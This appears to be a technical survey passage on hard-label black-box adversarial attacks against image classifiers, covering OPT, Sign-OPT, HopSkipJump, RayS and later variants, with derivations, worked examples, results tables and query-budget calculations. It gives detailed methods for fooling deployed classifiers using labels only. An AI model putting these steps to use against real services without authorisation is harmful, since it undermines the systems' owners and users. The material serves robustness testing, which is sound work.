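Each gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries, using 50 copies of each of 50 points. On Inception-v3, the attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. The same researchers' score-based attack needed a median of 11,550.

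### Measuring the boundary radius: OPT and Sign-OPT

Cheng and colleagues instead looked for a quantity that varies smoothly even though the label does not. They chose the boundary radius, the distance from the original picture x to the decision boundary along a direction θ:

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : C\!\left(x + \lambda\,\tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y\right\}$$

Here C gives the predicted label and y is the correct one. A small change in θ usually changes g(θ) only a little, so the attacker can minimise g with the random-direction method of the previous section, as the OPT attack does.

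The attacker finds g(θ) by bisection. Starting from the previous radius, OPT moves outwards or inwards by 1% at a time until it has one correctly labelled and one mislabelled point, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. Bisection finds a crossing, which is the nearest one only if the label changes once in that interval.

To estimate the gradient of g, OPT averages over 20 random directions u:

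$$\frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\; u, \qquad \beta = 0.005$$

Measuring each radius takes tens of queries, so one gradient estimate takes several hundred. Dividing by β also multiplies any bisection error by 200, so the attacker can't save many queries by stopping the bisection early. In the CIFAR-10 tests, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 0.145 after about 134,000 queries, slightly better than the Boundary Attack's result after 220,000.

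OPT also works on classifiers that have no gradient. Cheng and colleagues used it on gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no threshold tests. On handwritten digits, it reached an average distance of 0.61 after about 5,000 queries and 0.55 after 32,000.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) finds the sign of the change in radius with a single query. If the boundary lies at distance g(θ) in the current direction θ, the attacker queries the point at the same distance in a slightly different direction, θ + εu. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and the sign is −1. If the label is correct, the boundary is further away, and the sign is +1. Sign-OPT multiplies each sign by its u, averages the results over 200 directions and moves θ against the average. It then measures the new radius by bisection, once per step instead of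 once per direction.

On CIFAR-10, with an L2 bound of 0.5 and 4,000 queries per picture, the attacks found adversarial examples for the following shares of pictures:

| Attack | Success at 4,000 queries | Success at 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.3% | 29.2% |
| OPT | 37% | 61% |
| Sign-OPT | 73% | 95% |

The network had no defence, so a tester who ran the Boundary Attack for 4,000 queries would have reported it as almost perfectly robust.

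Sign-OPT also reached smaller average distances than Carlini–Wagner, 0.13 against 0.25. Poor tuning of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack probably explains much of this gap, because the OPT paper had measured 0.10 for that attack on a network of the same design and accuracy. Sign-OPT's convergence theorem is not very reassuring either. Its error bound contains a term proportional to D/√Q, where D is the input dimension and Q is the number of directions per step, and taking more steps does not reduce it. With D = 3,072 and Q = 200, this term is 217 times an unspecified constant.

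Cheng and colleagues also tried solving for a vector that agrees with all of the same signs, which did about as well as plain averaging. *Prior Convictions* had found a similar result for exact slopes, where least squares barely beat the average when queries were few. Signs are less suitable when some directions are known to be better than others. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds directions taken from other networks' gradients and measures the change in radius along them more precisely.

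Turning θ to shorten the radius is another way to find the normal. If the boundary is flat, with unit normal n, and lies at distance h from the original picture, then the radius along a unit vector θ is h/(n·θ), which is smallest when θ points along n.

### One round of HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the normal directly at a point on the boundary. It starts as the Boundary Attack does but uses every label, including those the random walk would discard. For an L2 bound, one round goes as follows.

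1. Start from a misclassified picture. In the first round, the attacker blends the original x with random noise and increases the share of noise until the label changes.
2. Bisect towards x. The attacker queries the midpoint between the misclassified picture and the original. If the midpoint is misclassified it replaces the outer end, and otherwise it replaces the inner end. The bisection stops when the interval is a fraction D^(−3/2) of its original length, which takes 18 queries on CIFAR-10. The attacker keeps the outer end, z, which lies just on the misclassified side.
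3. Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, evenly spread over all directions, and query z + δu_b for each. The answer φ_b is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The probe radius δ is the distance from x divided by D.
4. Subtract the mean answer φ̄ from every answer, multiply by the directions and average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\phi_b - \bar\phi\right)u_b$$

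5. Step from z in the direction of ĝ, further into the misclassified region. In round t, the step length starts at the current distance from x divided by √t. The attacker halves it until the new picture is misclassified.
6. Bisect towards x again, which gives the boundary point for the next round.

The number of probes, B, is 100 in the first round and grows with √t, so 25,000 queries are enough for about 50 rounds, the last of which uses about 700 probes. For an L-infinity bound, the step uses only the signs of the gradient estimate ĝ, and the bisection shrinks a box around x instead of moving along a line.

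Moving away from the original in step 5 can help the attacker find a closer point on the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.3 from x, and that z is on it but displaced sideways by 1, so its distance from x is 1.04. A step of length 1.04 exactly along the normal takes the picture to 1.34 from x in the perpendicular direction, with the sideways displacement still 1. Moving back along the line to x shrinks both distances in proportion, so the picture meets the boundary with a sideways displacement of only 0.22, at a distance of 0.37 from x.

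An imperfect estimate reduces the distance much less. If the cosine between ĝ and the normal is 0.14, most of the step adds new sideways displacement, and the distance falls only from 1.04 to 1.01. A shorter step of 0.3 would reduce it to 0.96. This is one reason to shorten the steps and use more probes as the attack goes on.

### Why the average points along the normal

Suppose the boundary is flat near z and z is exactly on it. Let n be the unit normal pointing into the misclassified region. A probe is then misclassified exactly when its direction u has a positive component along n, so φ is the sign of n·u. Split u into a part along the normal and a part w parallel to the boundary:

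$$u = (n\cdot u)\,n + w, \qquad \phi\,u = |n\cdot u|\,n + \phi\,w$$

The first term never points opposite to n. The second averages to zero, because each direction with parallel part w is as likely as the one with parallel part −w and the same component along n. Both get the same label, so their parallel parts cancel. The average is therefore a positive multiple of n.

For many networks, it is reasonable to assume that the decision boundary is flat over short distances. In a ReLU network, each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes the decision boundary of such a network as made of flat pieces, with bends where a neuron switches between the two states.

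This calculation also relies on the directions being evenly spread. SPSA's coin-flip vectors, with entries of +1 and −1, can fail when only labels are visible. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) gives an example in which the normals (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, ½, 0, …) produce the same sign for every coin-flip vector, because the second entry is never large enough to outweigh the first. These normals are 27 degrees apart, but no number of such queries can distinguish them. The problem is probably small for a normal spread over thousands of pixels, but evenly spread directions avoid it.

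### How much accuracy one-bit answers lose

The cosine between the averaged estimate and the normal n follows from the same two averages as for SPSA. For comparison, we scale each u to length √D, the length of a coin-flip vector. In high dimensions, n·u then behaves like a standard normal variable, so the expected component of the estimate along n, which is the average of |n·u|, is √(2/π), or about 0.80.

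For the squared length of the estimate, the B terms in which a direction meets itself contribute D each. The B(B − 1) terms in which two different directions meet contribute 2/π each on average. Dividing by B² gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{D + (B-1)\,\frac{2}{\pi}}{B}$$

and dividing 0.80 by the square root of this gives

$$\cos(\hat g, n) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\pi D/2 - 1}{B}}}$$

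The formula for exact slopes has D where this one has πD/2. An attacker with labels therefore needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many directions for the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the cosines are:

| Directions | Labels | Exact slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Reducing each answer to a single bit loses little accuracy in the gradient estimate. SPSA uses two queries per direction, so 200 queries cover 100 directions and give an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.18 to the true gradient. HopSkipJump uses one query per direction, and 200 labels at the decision boundary give 0.20. However, labels work only at the boundary, so the attacker must first get there and then return after every step.

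Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, proved a closely related result for orthogonal probe directions. The expected cosine is c√(B/D), where c approaches 0.80 in high dimensions. For 100 probes this again gives 0.14 on CIFAR-10, and only 0.02 on ImageNet pictures with 150,528 coordinates. At B = D it gives 0.80 instead of 0.62, so orthogonal directions are worth using when the attacker can make thousands of probes. Li and colleagues used the result to argue for saving queries by probing in fewer dimensions.

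The formula also shows why the label-only NES attack needed so many queries. It uses 50 queries on each point, so its 2,500 queries per step cover only 25 pairs of directions. Even with perfect scores, 25 directions give a cosine of about 0.01 on Inception-v3. Using the same 2,500 labels for 2,500 different directions at the boundary would give about 0.08.

Averaging can also tolerate some wrong answers. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), flipping each sign at random with a fixed probability η multiplies the expected answer by 1 − 2η. At η = 10%, the expected average shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction. Bisection is more fragile because one wrong answer can send it into the wrong half of the interval. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) observe in *PopSkipJump* that attacks designed for fixed answers often fail when the answers are random.

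### Errors from position, probe radius and curvature

The cosines in the table assume that z is exactly on a flat boundary. Bisection always leaves z slightly to one side, so a probe must cross the remaining gap before its label can change. The effect on the cosines depends on the size of this gap relative to δ/√D, the typical distance a probe moves along the normal.

If the gap is twice that distance, only about 2% of the probes get the correct label. On CIFAR-10 with 100 probes, the plain average would have a cosine of 0.02 with the normal, because the 98 directions with the same label add up to little more than noise. Subtracting the mean raises the cosine to about 0.07 by giving less weight to those 98 uninformative answers and more to the two that differ. If the gap is so large that all the labels agree, every term becomes zero and the round gives no gradient estimate.

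Chen and colleagues chose their bisection threshold and probe radius together so that probes land on both sides of the boundary. With their L2 settings, the gap between the current point and the boundary is never larger than δ/√D, so between 50% and 84% of the probes should be misclassified if the boundary is flat. This share is worth recording in any test, because a share that stays near 0% or 100% means the probes provide almost no information about the boundary's normal.

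A larger δ reduces the effect of the gap but increases the effect of the boundary's curvature. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius 1 and the probes are 0.1 long. The sphere curves away from its tangent plane by 0.005 over that length, but a CIFAR-10 probe typically moves only 0.0018 along the normal, so only about 3 probes in 1,000 would get the less common label. At a distance of 1, the radius Chen and colleagues recommend would be 0.0003, which is small enough that the same curvature has almost no effect.

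Curvature of this even kind weakens the estimate without changing its direction, because probe directions with parallel parts w and −w still get the same label. A boundary that bends more on one side than on the other does turn the estimate, and a corner close to z is an extreme case. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least 1 minus a term proportional to (δD)², so δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/D to keep the same guarantee as pictures get larger. On a CIFAR-10 network, making δ 10 or 100 times larger or smaller than their chosen value lowered the average cosine.

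Rounding can erase such small probes. At a distance of 1 from the original, the recommended radius moves a typical CIFAR-10 colour value by 0.000006, about 670 times less than one 8-bit brightness step. A classifier that accepts only 8-bit pictures would receive practically the same picture every time. When Li and colleagues attacked two commercial face-recognition services, they accounted for rounding by computing the average with the perturbations that remained afterwards, instead of the ones they had drawn. This corrects the directions, but if rounding removes the perturbation entirely, only a larger δ helps.

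### What HopSkipJump achieved in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and an undefended ResNet. The median L2 distances were:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Under the common L2 bound of 0.5, even HopSkipJump would have failed on more than half of the images after 1,000 queries. After 5,000 queries, its median distance was well below the bound. Under the L-infinity bound of 8/255, it fooled the classifier on about 70% of the images with 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to do the same. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Sign-OPT used about as many queries as HopSkipJump and sometimes reached a slightly smaller distance.

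Chen and colleagues also attacked a classifier with no useful gradient. It turned every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white and passed the result to a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined. With the threshold at half brightness, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. The flat-boundary argument does not strictly apply to such a model, but the averages still gave a useful direction.

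On an adversarially trained digit classifier, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples for 11.0% of the images after 50,000 queries, under an L-infinity bound of 0.3, while an iterative gradient attack with full access to the model found them for 7.4%. The classifier's accuracy under HopSkipJump was 87.58%, close to the accuracy previously measured under the best white-box attacks, so its robustness is unlikely to be merely the result of obscured gradients.

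Later attacks need fewer queries, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) says that estimating the normal still typically takes many, and that methods of recovering a gradient from labels work poorly in high dimensions, particularly under L-infinity bounds.

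## RayS and the search for the nearest boundary without a gradient

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT choose each step by averaging the labels of many random probes. RayS instead raises or lowers every colour value by the same amount, measures the distance to the boundary in that direction, and then looks for a shorter distance by flipping the sign of some of the changes. Chen and Gu designed it for the L-infinity bound, where earlier hard-label attacks, mostly built for L2, were much weaker than gradient attacks.

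A direction in RayS is a vector d of D signs, each +1 or −1, and the attack searches for the one with the smallest boundary radius g(d). OPT searches a continuous space of directions, so it needs the gradient of g. RayS can instead try a sign vector, compare its radius with the best so far and keep the better vector. There are 2^D sign vectors, about 10^925 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the order in which RayS tries them matters a great deal.

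### Why look only at corners

The pictures within an L-infinity distance ε of the original form a box, and the points x + εd are its corners. If the boundary is flat, the best place to look is a corner. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin m, and raising coordinate i by a small amount t reduces that lead by w_i t. Moving every coordinate by r, with the signs in d, reduces the lead by r times the sum of w_i d_i. The label therefore changes at

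$$g(d) = \frac{m}{\sum_i w_i d_i}$$

as long as the sum is positive. The sum is largest, and the radius smallest, when every d_i has the same sign as w_i. No other change inside the box can reduce the lead by more, because no coordinate may move further than ε.

Real boundaries are curved, so this argument is only a reason to expect good solutions at corners. Chen and Gu also cite earlier experiments in which the adversarial examples found by PGD lay mostly at corners. Neither argument guarantees that a box containing a misclassified picture also has a misclassified corner. RayS will probably miss an adversarial example that works only when certain pixels keep their original values, because RayS changes every pixel.

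### Flipping blocks of signs

The attack runs as follows.

1. Set the current direction to all +1 and the best radius to infinity.
2. Flip the signs of one block of coordinates. The first block is the whole vector, so the first direction tried is all −1.
3. Query the picture at the best radius so far along the new direction. This is the fast check. If the label is still correct, discard the direction and go on to the next block.
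4. If the label is wrong, bisect between zero and the best radius. When the midpoint is misclassified, it becomes the outer end of the interval, and when it has the correct label, it becomes the inner end. Stop when the interval is short enough. If the outer end is smaller than the old best radius, keep it and the new direction.
5. After trying every block of one size, divide the vector into twice as many blocks and repeat, until each block is a single coordinate or the queries run out.

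The infinite starting radius causes no problem, because the attack clips every colour value to its valid range. The first query is therefore a black picture. If the classifier misclassifies it, the first bisection starts from the radius at which every value has moved by the full range.

Suppose a picture has four coordinates, a lead of m = 0.6 and w = (−5, −2, 3, −1). The label is wrong when the lead falls by more than 0.6. In the direction (−, −, −, −), the lead falls by 5 times the radius, so the label changes at a radius of 0.12. After finding this radius, RayS tries flipping the signs in blocks of two, then one at a time.

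| Block flipped | New direction | Reduction at the best radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | (+, +, −, −) | −9 × 0.12 = −1.08 | Discard |
| Last two | (−, −, +, +) | 9 × 0.12 = 1.08 | Bisect, new radius 0.0675 |
| First | (+, −, +, +) | −1 × 0.0675 = −0.07 | Discard |
| Second | (−, +, +, +) | 5 × 0.0675 = 0.34 | Discard |
| Third | (−, −, −, +) | 3 × 0.0675 = 0.20 | Discard |
| Fourth | (−, −, +, −) | 11 × 0.0675 = 0.74 | Bisect, new radius 0.0548 |

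The first bisection queries the radii 0.06 (correct), 0.09 (wrong), 0.075 (wrong) and 0.0675 (wrong). The attack keeps 0.0675, the smallest radius that produced a wrong label. The second bisection also takes four queries. The final direction matches the sign of every w_i, and its exact radius is 0.6/11, or about 0.0545. Under a bound of 0.06, the attack would have failed until the last flip. The six trials took 14 queries, and four of them needed only one query each.

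The bisection in the printed algorithm has its two branches reversed, so it moves the outer end inwards when the midpoint has the correct label. In the second trial above, it would query 0.06, find the correct label and make 0.06 the outer end, then do the same at 0.03 and 0.015, and report a radius near zero for a picture that is still classified correctly. If the first midpoint were misclassified instead, the interval would close in on the old radius and the attack would miss the improvement. The printed single-coordinate version also resets its counter one step early, so it never flips the last coordinate. Chen and Gu's published code has neither error. Sending the final picture to the classifier once more would expose the reversed bisection.

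Sign-OPT uses the same one-query check but turns each answer into a sign and averages 200 of them, whereas RayS acts on each answer immediately. This saves queries but relies on the label changing only once along each direction. If an image is misclassified at a radius of 0.04 along some direction but correctly classified again at 0.12, a fast check at 0.12 will discard that direction even though it contains an adversarial example.

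Chen and Gu measure radii in L2 distance. Every sign vector has L2 length √D, about 55 on CIFAR-10, so dividing a radius by √D gives the change per coordinate. Their code stops bisecting when the interval is at most 0.001 in L2 distance, which takes 16 queries the first time and 11 once the radius has fallen to the usual bound of 8/255. The attacker can tune only this tolerance and the query limit. The attack makes no random choices, so repeating it on a deterministic classifier gives the same result and doesn't help when a run gets stuck.

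RayS uses blocks because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, a regularity that Ilyas and colleagues had used to improve NES. But it divides the image as a flat list of numbers. PyTorch stores all the red values first, then the green, then the blue, so the first of two half-size blocks contains the whole red channel and the upper half of the green one. With 32 blocks, each covers three rows of pixels, usually within one colour channel.

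### A direction that no single flip improves

Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, the single-coordinate version of RayS returns a direction d̂ for which

$$g(\hat d) \le g(d') \quad \text{for every } d' \text{ that differs from } \hat d \text{ in at most one sign.}$$

If a single flip could still shorten the radius, the search would find it on its next pass through the coordinates, so it could not have finished. The block version can reach the same kind of endpoint, because it becomes the single-coordinate version once its blocks have shrunk to one coordinate.

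The theorem compares d̂ with its D neighbours, which on CIFAR-10 means 3,072 of the 10^925 directions. When the boundary is flat, the best sign for each coordinate does not depend on the others, so a direction that no single sign flip improves is the best of all. On a curved boundary, two flips may help together when neither helps alone, and the search can stop far from the nearest boundary point.

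The guarantee also requires enough queries. On CIFAR-10, one pass through all the block sizes takes 6,655 fast checks, not counting bisection. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 coordinates, and 10,000 queries run out while the blocks still contain at least 19 coordinates. The guarantee therefore does not cover ImageNet results with a 10,000-query limit.

Even on CIFAR-10, the RayS code can miss the smallest improvements because its bisection has a tolerance of 0.001. When the direction is already good and all the w_i have similar sizes, correcting one sign at a radius of 8/255 shortens the L2 distance by only about 0.0011.

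### Ten thousand queries on undefended networks

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures per network, with at most 10,000 queries each. The L-infinity bound was 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The attacks succeeded on these shares of the pictures:

| Network | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.9% | 62.8% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
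| CIFAR-10 | 31.0% | 60.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 14.2% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 21.9% | 39.9% | 23.7% | 98.9% |

PGD succeeded on every picture, so each failure in the table is a failure of the attack.

On the ResNet-50, HopSkipJump needed a median of 183 queries and RayS 296, counting only successful attacks. These medians aren't directly comparable, because HopSkipJump's covers only the 199 pictures it broke, while RayS's also includes hundreds of harder ones.

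The comparison puts OPT and Sign-OPT at a disadvantage, as Chen and Gu acknowledge for Sign-OPT. Both attacks look for the boundary point nearest in L2 distance, which often differs from the input by a large amount in a few coordinates. In the four-coordinate example, reaching that point changes the first coordinate by 0.077, while reaching the best corner changes every coordinate by 0.0545. An attack that solved the L2 problem perfectly would therefore fail a test with an L-infinity bound of 0.06. The poor results of OPT and Sign-OPT show that they are badly suited to this test, but are not evidence that they are ineffective under an L2 bound.

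HopSkipJump has an L-infinity version, so the choice of norm is unlikely to be the only reason it did worse than RayS. It nearly matched RayS on CIFAR-10 but fell behind on ImageNet, which has about fifty times as many coordinates. The gap is probably mainly because a few hundred random probes reveal very little about a boundary's normal in 150,528 dimensions, while RayS begins with a handful of large blocks. Other researchers later found the same gap on ImageNet, with HopSkipJump at 12.7% and RayS at 98.8% on a ResNet-50 with newer weights.

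### Forty thousand queries on defended networks

Chen and Gu then tested five CIFAR-10 networks that their developers had trained to be robust, using 1,000 test pictures, a bound of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per picture. Adversarial training and TRADES were well-established methods. Sensible Adversarial Training, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation Training were newer and had reported better results. The networks kept the following accuracy:

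| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy loss | PGD, margin loss | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

Both PGD columns are for 100 steps. On the first two networks, accuracy under RayS was within a few points of accuracy under PGD, even though RayS uses only labels. On the other three, RayS reduced accuracy much more than PGD did. Under PGD, the three newer methods had looked more robust than adversarial training, but under RayS they looked less robust.

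Chen and Gu's explanation is that PGD follows a loss, which may be a poor guide to how close a picture is to being misclassified. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.50 for two pictures. For the first, a single wrong class has 0.45. For the second, nine wrong classes have about 0.056 each. The cross-entropy loss is the same for both, although the first picture is almost misclassified. RayS instead compares boundary radii, and a smaller radius is always better for the attacker. The same is true of other hard-label attacks, and HopSkipJump also left the last network with lower accuracy than PGD with cross-entropy did.

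The table supports this explanation in part. On Feature Scattering, changing only PGD's loss, to the margin loss, lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 54.8%, which closed 15.6 points of the 25.9-point gap between PGD and RayS. Chen and Gu say that similar counterexamples exist for the margin loss, but they call their account partial. The AutoAttack result for Adversarial Interpolation Training is stronger evidence that the loss was the problem, because a gradient attack with a different loss lowered accuracy below even the RayS figure.

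Chen and Gu also report the average decision boundary distance, which is the L-infinity radius averaged over all test pictures, including those whose radius exceeds the bound. With RayS, the average was 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.030 for Feature Scattering. It doesn't depend on the chosen bound, but it does depend on the attack. On the same adversarially trained network, HopSkipJump gave 0.060 and Sign-OPT gave 0.202. Each figure is the average distance one attack reached, so it is an upper bound on the true average. In Chen and Gu's plots, the RayS averages settled after around 10,000 iterations. This would happen whether the search had found the nearest boundary or was stuck at a direction it could no longer improve.

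The published code includes a larger comparison of 16 networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with the same limit of 40,000 queries. For 12 of the networks, accuracy under RayS was 0.2 to 5.8 points higher than their developers had reported under attack. The four exceptions were the three newer methods above and MART, whose accuracy was 62.2% under RayS against a reported 65.0%. RayS therefore overstates the robustness of most robust networks by a few points. Chen and Gu recommend AutoAttack for the best available estimate and offer RayS as a check for models that only look robust.

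### Comparing directions without measuring them

Bisection is the part of RayS that uses the most queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, observed that an attacker can tell which of two directions is better without knowing either radius exactly. Their attack flips two neighbouring blocks in turn to get two new directions, and queries both at the best radius so far. If neither fools the classifier, the attack keeps the old direction. If only one does, it switches to that one. If both do, it lowers the radius, raising it again if neither direction works, until only one succeeds.

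The best radius to try is the one within which each direction has an even chance of crossing the boundary. The two results then differ half the time, so the attacker needs two attempts on average, or four queries. Wang and colleagues put a RayS bisection at about ten queries. The improved version of their attack estimates the even-chance radius from a curve fitted to measured radii, and it used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison in practice.

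On the ResNet-50, with a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, this version succeeded on 99.3% of images with a median of 273 queries, compared with 98.8% and 721 for RayS. Implementations of the attack should follow the written description, because the printed listing updates the ends of the search interval in the wrong order. When both directions succeed at the old radius and both fail at half of it, the listing searches below the half radius, although the answer lies between the half radius and the old one.

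### Blocks that fit the starting pattern

ADBA keeps the all-ones start and the fixed blocks of RayS. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, criticises the all-ones start for ignoring what is known about which changes fool image classifiers, and the fixed blocks for causing what it calls gain cancellation. If a block contains two coordinates with weights w of 3 and −3 and both currently have a plus sign, flipping them together changes nothing, although one sign is wrong. This is likely to happen often, because in convolutional networks the largest 2% of gradient entries changed sign at almost every pixel.

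The paper's own attack, DPAttack, divides the picture into small squares and uses JPEG's transform to compute how strongly each spatial frequency varies from square to square. It then draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies and takes the sign of the noise at each coordinate as a candidate starting direction, all without querying the classifier. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away along such a direction, compared with 0.518 along RayS's starting direction. DPAttack also tries a pattern of coloured squares and starts with whichever direction has the closer boundary.

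The starting pattern consists of runs of coordinates with the same sign, and DPAttack never splits a run. It combines runs into groups and flips the signs of these groups in pairs, as ADBA does, moving from large groups to small ones. On ImageNet this reduces about 150,000 coordinates to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the size of the squares.

With a bound of 0.05 on ResNet-50, the attacks succeeded on these shares of 200 pictures:

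| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

DPAttack has a large advantage over RayS when an attacker has a hundred queries, but none when a tester has five thousand. The advantage is also smaller on robust networks. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with 1,000 queries, the better of two DPAttack versions succeeded on 22.5% of pictures and RayS on 20.5%. The test used 200 pictures, so the difference is only four pictures and could easily be chance. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on 50.5% and RayS on 44.5%.

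A separate test on a robust ImageNet network, with 500 queries, supports the criticism of fixed blocks. With fixed blocks, the all-ones start succeeded on 45.0% of pictures and the new start on 37.0%. The new start reached 50.5% when its own runs were used as the blocks, so the search no longer cut across its pattern.

The same paper proves that RayS's final direction agrees to a certain degree with the signs of the true gradient, even though RayS never estimates that gradient. The proof assumes that the loss is nearly linear over short distances and that the search picks nearly the most influential block at every size. The second assumption is strong, because RayS takes the blocks in a fixed order and accepts any that helps. Measurements on 1,000 ImageNet pictures are more convincing, because the cosine between the RayS direction and the gradient's signs rose steadily with the number of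 queries. On a network with an informative gradient, RayS therefore moves towards much the same corner as a white-box sign step.

### Reaching a chosen class

All the tests so far count any wrong label as a success. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. RayS often cannot begin such an attack, because none of the directions it tries reach that class. In *GuidedRay* (September 2026), Yuan, Shen and colleagues gave RayS 10,000 queries to find any direction that reached a randomly chosen class. It found one for 41.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures and for none of the ImageNet pictures. Until a direction succeeds, RayS keeps flipping blocks of the same all-ones vector, and most of its trials are nearly identical. The average cosine between two of its CIFAR-10 trial directions was 0.994.

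GuidedRay starts from a picture of the target class. It alters that picture at random, by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and takes the sign of the difference from the original at each coordinate. It then uses one query to test a point along the resulting direction. If the classifier returns the target class, GuidedRay bisects and continues with the ordinary RayS search. Otherwise it makes another variation.

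With 5,000 queries, the targeted attacks succeeded on these shares of 1,000 pictures:

| Data set and bound | RayS | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 38.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 3.0% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | 0.0% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet figure rose to 77.4% with 30 pictures of the target class instead of one. Starting RayS in a single direction taken from a target-class picture improved its CIFAR-100 results only modestly, so most of the gain came from trying many directions. Yuan and colleagues also report that their one-query test accepted 47.2% of such directions on ImageNet. That is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, which checked 200 radii along each direction and found the target class in only 10.1% of directions. The success rates in the table do not depend on either figure.

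Robust accuracy normally counts any wrong label as an error, and by that standard the untargeted version of GuidedRay, which starts from random noise, does only slightly better than RayS. On ImageNet, with a bound of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of pictures and RayS on 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.01, the rates were 56.6% and 54.1%.

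## Setting the query budget

The success rate of a black-box attack depends heavily on how many queries it may use, so a tester has to choose a budget before the test and check afterwards that it was large enough.

### From settings to a total

For an attack that estimates gradients, the number of queries per picture is

$$Q = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(q_t + b_t + s_t\right)$$

where T is the number of steps. In step t, the attack uses q_t queries to estimate the gradient, b_t for bisection and s_t to test the new picture.

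SPSA needs no bisection. A small run might use 100 random directions per step. Each step then takes 200 probes and one test of the new picture, so 100 steps take 20,100 queries. With the 8,192 directions that Uesato and colleagues preferred, 100 steps would take about 1.64 million queries.

HopSkipJump makes 100√t probes in round t, which adds up to about 23,900 over 50 rounds. For a CIFAR-10 image under an L2 bound, the bisection in each round takes 18 queries, or 900 in total. Allowing two queries per round for choosing the step length brings the budget to 24,900 queries, 96% of which are probes.

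A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. The accuracy of each estimate depends on the ratio of directions to coordinates, so the same accuracy takes 49 times as many directions. The number of bisection queries rises only from 18 to 26, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of coordinates.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, same number of directions | ImageNet, same accuracy per estimate |
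|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA, 100 steps | 20,100 | 20,100 | 980,100 |
| HopSkipJump, 50 rounds | 24,900 | 25,300 | 1,172,500 |

The last column is a conservative figure, because an attack can succeed with worse estimates. After 20,000 queries, Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump attack reached a median L2 distance of 0.84 on an ImageNet ResNet and 0.13 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, or about 0.002 per coordinate in both cases. The attack did worse on the larger ImageNet images when the budget was small, with 0.025 per coordinate after 1,000 queries compared with 0.010 on CIFAR-10. It had also not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

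An attacker can also try to use fewer steps. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, add momentum to Sign-OPT. Their attack keeps a running record of past gradient estimates, uses it to predict where the search is heading, and estimates the next gradient there. They prove that the gap to the best radius shrinks in proportion to 1/T² over T steps, compared with the usual guarantee of 1/T for plain gradient descent. The proof relies on standard assumptions about the function being minimised, which the boundary radius of a real network may not satisfy.

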